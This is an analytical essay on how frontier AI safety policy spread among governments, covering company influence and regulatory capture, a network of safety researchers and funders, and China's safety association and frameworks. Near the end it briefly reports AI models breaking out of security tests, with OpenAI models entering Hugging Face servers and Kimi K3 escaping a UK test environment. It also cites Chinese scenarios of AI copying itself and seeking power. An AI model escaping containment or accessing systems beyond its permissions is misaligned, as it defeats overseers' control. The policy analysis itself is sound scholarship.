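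Companies control access to their models, so they can veto a voluntary testing scheme and have considerable influence over its terms. This control also helps explain why governments settled for voluntary testing, because a minister who wanted results before a summit had to accept the access companies offered. It explains compute thresholds much less well, because a legislature can set them in law without the companies' permission.

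### What experts said in interviews

Wei and colleagues studied these routes most directly. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts: two current or former congressional staff, five academics and researchers, six people at American think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, and four people from European and British think tanks. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in the United States.

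| Way of influencing policy | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering debate toward certain problems, measures or remedies | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, social events and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
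| Status | Trading on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Five other mechanisms, including the movement of staff between government and industry, came up in three to six interviews each. The counts measure what informed outsiders noticed, not how much each mechanism changed policy. The sample was small, and the printed list may have prompted some answers.

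Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Most of those who worried about capture feared it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

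Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found a similar emphasis in press coverage. They sorted capture into 27 mechanisms and identified 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest demands restraint. They openly criticize the industry and say their method cannot measure how much capture occurs. But both studies suggest that AI companies have mainly used their influence to hold regulation back. That helps explain why the institutes and commitments were voluntary, and makes it harder to credit companies with the spread of binding thresholds.

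### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

By late 2026 some company leaders were asking for much stricter rules, and critics again complained of regulatory capture. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month.

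On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a way to pace the whole frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

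David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that an audit costs roughly the same whether a company earns millions or billions, so a large laboratory with one family of models can afford it but a business with many small custom models can't. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also objected that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs was about one-hundredth of the computation used for leading models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had raised the same worry in July, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process would require.

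The fixed-cost argument is sound but limited, because it mostly concerns where to set the threshold. Sacks wrote in an October post that some ideas in an "Anthropic-written" bill could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A higher threshold would meet much of his objection. Sacks prefers to rely on product liability, under which companies would pay for harm after it happened (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

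Parts of Amodei's plan also look like odd choices if he meant to protect Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. An established company seeking protection would want the opposite on both points. The speed limit is more ambiguous, since it would slow the leading companies but might also preserve their lead.

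OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, published in June 2026, is more vulnerable to the charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption, the barring of state laws, in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk that the rest of the scheme depended on.

### Companies on both sides

AI companies wanted different things, so it is hard to say that they decided policy as a group. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia campaigned for open models, and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Two months earlier, Trump had backed away from an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies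 before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the scheme, while Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta led the push against it. Private influence on the decision was striking, but it went against the wishes of two leading developers.

Agreement between a company and a government doesn't show who persuaded whom. Officials may have adopted the company's idea, the company may have volunteered for something it expected officials to impose, or both may have listened to the same researchers. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 are a rare case in which the order of events is clear, but the bill they changed never became law.

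The 10²⁵ threshold that Sacks attacked seems to have passed from European legislators to a company. The EU put it into law in 2024, over the objections of companies that wanted a higher one. If Sacks described the draft bill correctly, Anthropic then proposed the same threshold to Congress.

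## The case that researchers, think tanks and funders spread the ideas

Companies and governments may have agreed on these policies partly because both took advice from the same researchers. By 2023 a fairly small network of AI safety specialists had spent years thinking about how to test dangerous models and regulate the companies that build them. Its members briefed officials in London, Washington and Brussels, took posts in the new institutes, and often relied on the same philanthropic funders. If this network supplied the ideas, governments could have adopted similar policies without copying one another.

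### What makes experts an epistemic community

The standard account of how expert networks affect international policy is *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They may come from different disciplines, but they have to share four things:

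- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards of evidence for judging claims in their field
- policy aims, in the form of common practices that they apply to the problem because they think people will be better off.

Such a community gains influence when officials face a problem they don't understand and ask its members for advice. The answers affect what the officials think is at stake for their country. Some members then take posts in ministries and international bodies, which helps their influence last. When this happens in several capitals, policies become more alike because they have a common source, which is another case of Galton's problem.

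Haas distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they treat evidence. If new findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while a lobby would carry on. During the negotiations over the ozone layer, for example, corporate atmospheric scientists stuck to their conclusions even though these went against their company's immediate economic interests.

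*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that researchers had mostly applied the concept of epistemic communities to groups of scientists, one case at a time. The AI safety network is more mixed and includes philosophers, policy analysts and grant-makers as well as machine-learning researchers.

### Whether AI safety researchers fit the definition

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University studied how this network sustains itself. According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community. Its founding ideas came from the study of risks to human survival, effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning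 to do the most good) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. The activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might join a reading group, find career advice on a forum, join an AI company and then read safety research on the same forum. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, Ahmed and colleagues expect them to keep influencing debates about AI.

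Their definition is looser than Haas's, since it requires shared values and ways of producing knowledge but not shared policy aims. They also studied the community's culture, which can explain why its members give similar advice but does not show whether governments followed it.

The community meets Haas's test of shared values fairly easily. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that people in the field tend to describe its goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which fits poorly with the simple view that AI safety covers any work to reduce harm from AI. This focus on catastrophes separates them from AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

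It is less clear whether AI experts share causal beliefs. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for British policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI experts disagreed about which risks to prioritise, whereas most climate scientists share basic beliefs about the main dangers. But an epistemic community can be one group within a divided profession, as in Haas's own example of Keynesian economists. AI safety researchers broadly agree that more capable models could escape human control or help people build weapons, and that developers may not foresee these abilities. A minister who consults them hears a real consensus, though only among one group of AI experts.

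Of Haas's tests, the AI safety community fits shared standards of evidence least well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths. They rely heavily on forecasts and forum debate. Haas required only that members accept each other's standards, but outsiders often don't accept them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dismissed the focus on cataclysm as "speculative science fiction". In a later study that supports the community's concern about speed, researchers asked specialists and forecasters when AI models would reach certain abilities relevant to biological weapons. They found that models had already passed some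 thresholds that experts had not expected until after 2030. This is stronger evidence of how fast models improve than of how much damage they will do.

The community agrees more about safety practices than about law. A survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, listed on Markus Anderljung's staff profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found overwhelming support for many safety practices. People with similar worries disagreed about licensing. Several think-tank researchers wanted the government to license developers of advanced models, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

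### How the ideas reached governments

Members of the community proposed some policies before governments took them up. The British taskforce's definition of frontier AI matched a post written for GovAI two months earlier, and some of the same researchers had already suggested using training computation to decide which models to regulate. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a network of policy groups on 19 April 2023, almost a month before Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Alstott said he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, made the email public.

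Researchers sometimes published recommendations after a government had already announced a similar policy. The guide by Janjeva and colleagues, published in August 2023, came from the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. It recommended assessing AI systems before release, especially frontier ones, and exploring licensing. Two months earlier, Rishi Sunak had announced that companies would give his officials early access to their models. The guide can't have prompted that decision, although CLTR staff may have privately given similar advice before then.

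Researchers also moved into government, some in more than one country. Markus Anderljung, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, advised the UK Cabinet Office on AI regulation while on secondment from GovAI. He later became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out ways for developers to meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. He has also been an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and a member of an OECD expert group on the future of AI. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the British taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The testing team he started became METR, which helped companies design their safety frameworks. Jason Matheny oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before leading RAND,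 where Alstott, a former White House colleague, also worked.

Fellowships brought in more junior staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays technology specialists to work in government offices and think tanks. According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a 1970 law lets non-profits cover the salaries of such fellows. By October 2023, Horizon had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity with each of the three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Other fellows had worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees that were developing AI rules.

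GovAI trains people on a larger scale. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 18,000 applications in 2025 for a three-month fellowship in London or Washington, which took 74 or 81 people (the report gives both figures). About 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Former participants in GovAI's programmes went to organisations including the British institute, the US Senate, CLTR and Google DeepMind. GovAI also lent staff to Britain's technology department and the OECD, and advised AI companies on writing and applying their safety frameworks.

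Much of the funding for these organisations came from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of its money. Bordelon reported these grants:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety work |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Founding the think tank |
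| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| First Horizon fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Fellowship costs |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Grant to the group, which organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity research |

Coefficient Giving still funded GovAI in 2025, when GovAI's spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. The organisations also share people. Helen Toner, a GovAI board member, was CSET's interim executive director, and Matheny was its founding director.

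There is a good case that one community of researchers, think tanks and funders worked in several capitals at once. Its influence also helps explain the content of the policies, which the other accounts leave largely unexplained. Summit deadlines explain when governments acted, and the companies' control of their models explains why testing was voluntary. Neither explains why governments worried about AI chose to test whether models could help build a biological weapon rather than, say, audit hiring software. The AI safety community had set that priority years earlier. Even in China, an internationally connected group of experts developed the country's counterpart to the safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

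The common funding weakens the case in one respect. Haas thought cooperation between experts in different countries was strong evidence of an epistemic community when they shared no material interest. A common funder is a material interest, so researchers in London and Washington may have given the same advice because they had reached the same conclusions, because one grant-maker had picked people who already agreed, or both.

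### The 2023 dispute over staff

In October 2023 journalists in both countries questioned whether these researchers should have such a large role in policy. The Citizens, a British journalism non-profit, criticised the Frontier AI Taskforce in its report *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) and in the Byline Times article *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

It raised concerns about four people. Matt Clifford's company had raised £130 million the year before from investors who included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google between 2016 and 2022. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had helped that institute obtain $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open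 Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky.

The article quotes no reply from the four men, and the technology department did not respond to its questions. The taskforce's first progress report had said all appointees would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. Ian Hogarth, the chair, also had a duty to identify and deal with his own conflicts.

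The Citizens' criticism combines two kinds of conflict that would probably push policy in different directions. Google had a commercial interest in rules it could accept, while Open Philanthropy wanted governments to take catastrophic risks more seriously. The charge of a commercial conflict fits Clifford best, since he was negotiating with companies while an executive of one of them had invested in his business. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* reports that he has since joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. His later job isn't evidence that he was biased in 2023, but it does show how easily people move between these roles.

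In Washington, the dispute was about Horizon. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder had policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Both were concerned about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a senior Open Philanthropy staff member sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

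Those named disputed the criticism. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic into philanthropy. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, said strict guidelines stopped funders from influencing RAND's findings. Spokespeople for several of the senators and committees said fellows worked under supervision or that members made their own decisions.

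Zwetsloot's denial is hard to reconcile fully with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot argued, reasonably, that offices without their own technical staff were likely to be overpowered by corporate lobbyists. According to Lazzaro, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

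The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it complains that effective altruists and longtermists receive "outsized resources". Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks accused Open Philanthropy of paying for propaganda and pointed to a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of one funder.

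### Network, access and changed decisions

Critics often fail to separate three claims: that the network existed, that it had access to officials, and that it changed what governments decided. Its existence is hard to dispute, since its members publicly list their positions, funders and former employers. The evidence of access is also good. Alstott's proposal reached dozens of congressional staff, and after he testified to senators in September 2023, Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

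Showing that the network changed decisions is much harder. Haas asked researchers to identify a community's members and beliefs, trace their activities, show their influence on officials at particular moments, name realistic alternatives that this influence ruled out, and consider other explanations. He also asked them to compare places where the community was active with places where it was not, and periods before and after it became active. Most of the press coverage includes only the first few of these steps.

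Licensing is a useful test of influence, because the community had such good access. Alstott, Matheny, Altman and Paul Scharre of CNAS all supported it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put it into a legislative framework. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow, though a spokesperson would not say whether the fellow had worked on the plan. The community may well have helped put licensing on the agenda, but Congress never passed it.

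The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile commentary, says that RAND "heavily shaped" President Biden's executive order. This claim is more serious because the order took effect. It is also plausible, since RAND's leaders had recently worked in the White House and knew the officials involved. To confirm it, a researcher would need to know which provisions RAND staff proposed and what officials would have written without them.

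The strongest evidence that these groups influenced policy is in definitions and technical details, such as the British taskforce's definition of frontier AI. Anderljung also had a formal role in drafting the EU's code, but only after European legislators had decided which duties it would cover. Haas drew a similar conclusion from one of the studies he introduced, on economists who helped plan the postwar economy: experts influenced the form of particular policies, but the distribution of power between states limited how far governments followed them.

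A comparison with earlier years also supports this case. In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams (2021, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, including officials from the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. They were widely sceptical of existing arrangements for catastrophic risk, and several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. The sample was small and grew from the researchers' own contacts. GovAI and CSET already existed by then, so the network had formed years before governments adopted its ideas. ChatGPT's release then created the kind of uncertainty that, in Haas's theory, leads officials to seek expert advice.

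Political interest later fell again while the network kept growing. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises CLTR on AI policy, contrasts the 2023 summit with the 2025 summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. She tells colleagues to make better arguments, look for policies that also serve governments' other goals, and have proposals ready for when interest returns. Her advice suggests she does not think the community controls the agenda.

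*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis at William & Mary, examines why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China. Kalish compared case studies of the two countries from 2015 to 2024 and found that the movement had many features of an epistemic community in both. In the United States, the Biden administration was receptive at first, but political divisions, pressure to deregulate and a renewed focus on strategic uses of AI later pushed safety aside. The Chinese government supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a place in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that great-power rivalry limited what the experts could achieve, however well organised they were.

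The explanation is plausible, but two cases can't test it very well. The United States and China are on opposite sides of the same rivalry, so comparing them can't show how the movement would have fared without it. The American decline could also be due as much to a change of president as to competition with China. Britain would make a useful third case, because the same community was active there and Britain is not one of the two main rivals. Its institute survived a change of government, but ministers replaced the word "safety" in its name with "security".

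## The case that governments borrowed for their own reasons

Officials, companies and researchers carried safety ideas to many governments, which used them differently. Britain set up a well-funded body that tests models. India and France spread the job over several existing organisations and said nothing about AI that humans might fail to control. China founded an association that discusses existential risk abroad but tests no models itself. On this view, the differences matter more than the common source, because states took up safety policy for status, a seat in negotiations, industrial strategy or domestic politics, and kept the parts that served those aims.

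The broad claim that governments borrowed for their own reasons is almost impossible to refute, because every government has some reason for what it does. It is informative only if those reasons predict which parts of a policy idea a government kept, which it dropped and when it acted. China is the best test because it was outside the working relationships between allied countries' AI safety institutes and had little reason to follow the US.

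### How China's association came about

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), using dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. These sources are better evidence of how the association came about than of why the leadership approved it, because China's top leaders rarely explain such decisions to outsiders.

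Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. However, regulators cared more about "content security", which meant keeping politically unwelcome material out of the output of algorithms and chatbots.

In 2023 leading Chinese academics signed the international statement on extinction risk, and Chinese representatives were at Bletchley when Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that a small group of well-connected experts then began to want a Chinese institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. In July the Party leadership set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant.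 Over the following months, rival groups set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and seemed to be competing for the national role.

CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit, where its backers described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its phone number and address were both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and four people stood out among its builders:

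- **Fu Ying**, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper, although its website did not list her.
- **Andrew Yao** is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.
- **Xue Lan**, who advises China's cabinet, chaired the body that wrote the 2021 norms.
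- **Zeng Yi**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs a similar institute for the city of Beijing.

These people look very much like members of an epistemic community, and Singer and colleagues call the association a victory for them. But Singer and colleagues also think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. If so, the government decided how much of the experts' idea to use.

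### Why it is a network and tests no models

The association brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues argue that a network let the government avoid choosing a winner among these organisations and decide later who should oversee frontier models. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, may have been included to represent development, since it had little record in AI safety but coordinated more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association.

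Canada, France and India also chose networks, but China probably didn't copy the idea from France or India. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", four months before those two countries announced theirs. Competition among the Chinese groups is enough to explain China's choice.

China left out testing even though it had the skills to do it. Three of the association's members already tested models, and some of their tests covered catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. But CnAISDA seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues connect this to industrial strategy. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, showing that China could compete at the frontier,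 and the leadership wanted AI to drive economic growth. The association represented China abroad without placing new requirements on Chinese developers.

The timing is also consistent with China wanting a seat in negotiations. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the international network of institutes had left China out at the start, and China was positioning the association to "take a seat at the table". The association's name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

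AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA as more of a platform for engagement, in contrast to the supervision system that the Party had called for in 2024. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

By then China had also founded its own international AI organisation. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began work in Shanghai in July 2026, with Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among its founding members. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that it would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. It had not entirely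 replaced CnAISDA, which organised a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure that same week, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). Still, a government that mainly wanted to learn how to test models would have had little use for a 29-member organisation.

### What China adapted for use at home

Status and diplomacy explain the association fairly well, but they can't explain safety measures aimed at Chinese companies, because few foreigners would notice those measures. Several of them began abroad, and China changed them when it adopted them.

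Company commitments are one example. Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set under an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, CnAISDA convened a session at which an updated version appeared. The update added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

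In the same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a frontier safety framework for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk and can lead a developer to stop work on a model or withhold it. For biological risks, the framework prescribes two sets of test questions written by American research groups, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, so at least this part was borrowed.

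Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. Their argument is a good example of policy translation, because it would make a practice that Western companies adopted voluntarily part of China's system for handling disasters such as floods and epidemics. China's Emergency Response Law divides that work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety frameworks belong in the first two phases. A developer prepares by deciding in advance which capabilities would trigger which safeguards, and monitors by testing for those capabilities at set intervals.

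Regulators have moved in the same direction, mostly through guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 was the first to describe a future loss of control. Its drafters thought AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. They expanded the scenario in 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a third version of the framework from September 2026. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

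The imported ideas have so far changed the Chinese government's plans more than its enforcement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that China's emergency guidelines for AI mention frontier risks only briefly, and that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law created no legal requirements. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content, and that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance.

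### The plans and the essay of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. China had no national AI law at the time. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to accelerate basic, comprehensive AI legislation") reports that the drafters would draw on China's own experience of governing AI and that safety standards would cover a system's whole life cycle. Ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'") reports that Wang also promised regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can try new products under looser rules, and transition periods to ease the burden on companies. Britain's financial regulator popularised sandboxes in 2016, so a law that officials present as homegrown may still contain borrowed parts.

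Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an unusually blunt essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post warns that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

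Besides the warning, Qing Yuan's essay argued that there was no mature model of AI governance to copy, that each state had the right to choose a model that suited it, and that nobody should impose a single regulatory template. It also criticised unnamed countries for export controls and for forming small clubs that bypass the United Nations. Writing in a Party journal, Qing Yuan thus accepted a fear that Western researchers had done much to develop, but denied that the West should decide how to respond to it.

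Chinese officials had reacted similarly two months earlier, when Dario Amodei asked for China's cooperation in slowing frontier development. According to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Beijing rejected the plan while releasing its own updated risk framework. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability". China came to take climate change seriously after a turning point in the late 2000s, and *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority for Chinese policymakers instead of a foreign demand.

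### India and France

India and France had easier access to the summits than China did, since France hosted the 2025 meeting and India the 2026 one. Both announced their counterparts to the safety institutes in January 2025. Singer and colleagues point out that neither government mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, a main concern at Bletchley.

France already had a body that covered innovation as well as safety, and it left "safety" out of the title of its summit. The reported lobbying for Mistral over the EU's AI Act suggests that France also had an industry to promote. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, a title that emphasizes what AI does for people over its dangers.

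The two cases support the view that governments reshape the ideas they adopt, but they are weaker evidence of motive. A government that left loss of control out of its announcement may have done so deliberately, or it may have repeated what others were saying at the time. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the Paris summit, and Singer and colleagues observe that the early focus on catastrophic risk had faded across the group. France and India may therefore have been following that shift rather than resisting the earlier focus. Both announcements came within weeks of the Paris summit, which also suggests that summits still worked as deadlines.

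### Whether governments simply saw the same evidence

Governments may not have borrowed much. Powerful models appeared everywhere at about the same time, and officials with similar worries could have arrived at similar remedies. Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's. They show that Chinese guidance, the EU's code for general-purpose models and California's law all list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers.

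One Chinese policy fits this explanation very well. In August 2023, about three months before Bletchley, China began requiring providers of public-facing generative AI to pass a security assessment before release. It therefore had compulsory pre-deployment checks before Britain or the United States had founded an institute to carry out voluntary ones. On paper the Chinese checks closely resemble Western safety testing, but the resemblance is almost accidental because they grew out of content control. Providers had to show, among other things, that their models upheld "core socialist values".

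Events in 2026 gave governments more shared evidence. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's institute. Wang mentioned the year's many safety incidents when announcing China's plans, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) ("Planning agency: countries must face AI safety challenges together"). These incidents may have added urgency to work that had already begun. Caixin notes that China's justice minister had promised faster research on AI legislation at the annual session of parliament, months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

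Shared evidence explains the first wave of institutes even less well. In 2023 and 2024 governments had little direct evidence that a model could escape control, and Singer and colleagues still called the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive in mid-2025. When evidence is that thin, officials depend on other people to interpret it, and those people were not independent of one another. Yao and Xue wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists, and in September 2024 they signed a joint statement calling for "emergency preparedness". Three months later, a Chinese standards committee published draft guidelines on emergency response for AI. The committee may have started drafting before the statement appeared, and it could draw on China's existing emergency law. But since people who advised Beijing had helped write the international warnings, it seems unlikely that China reached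 its conclusions independently.

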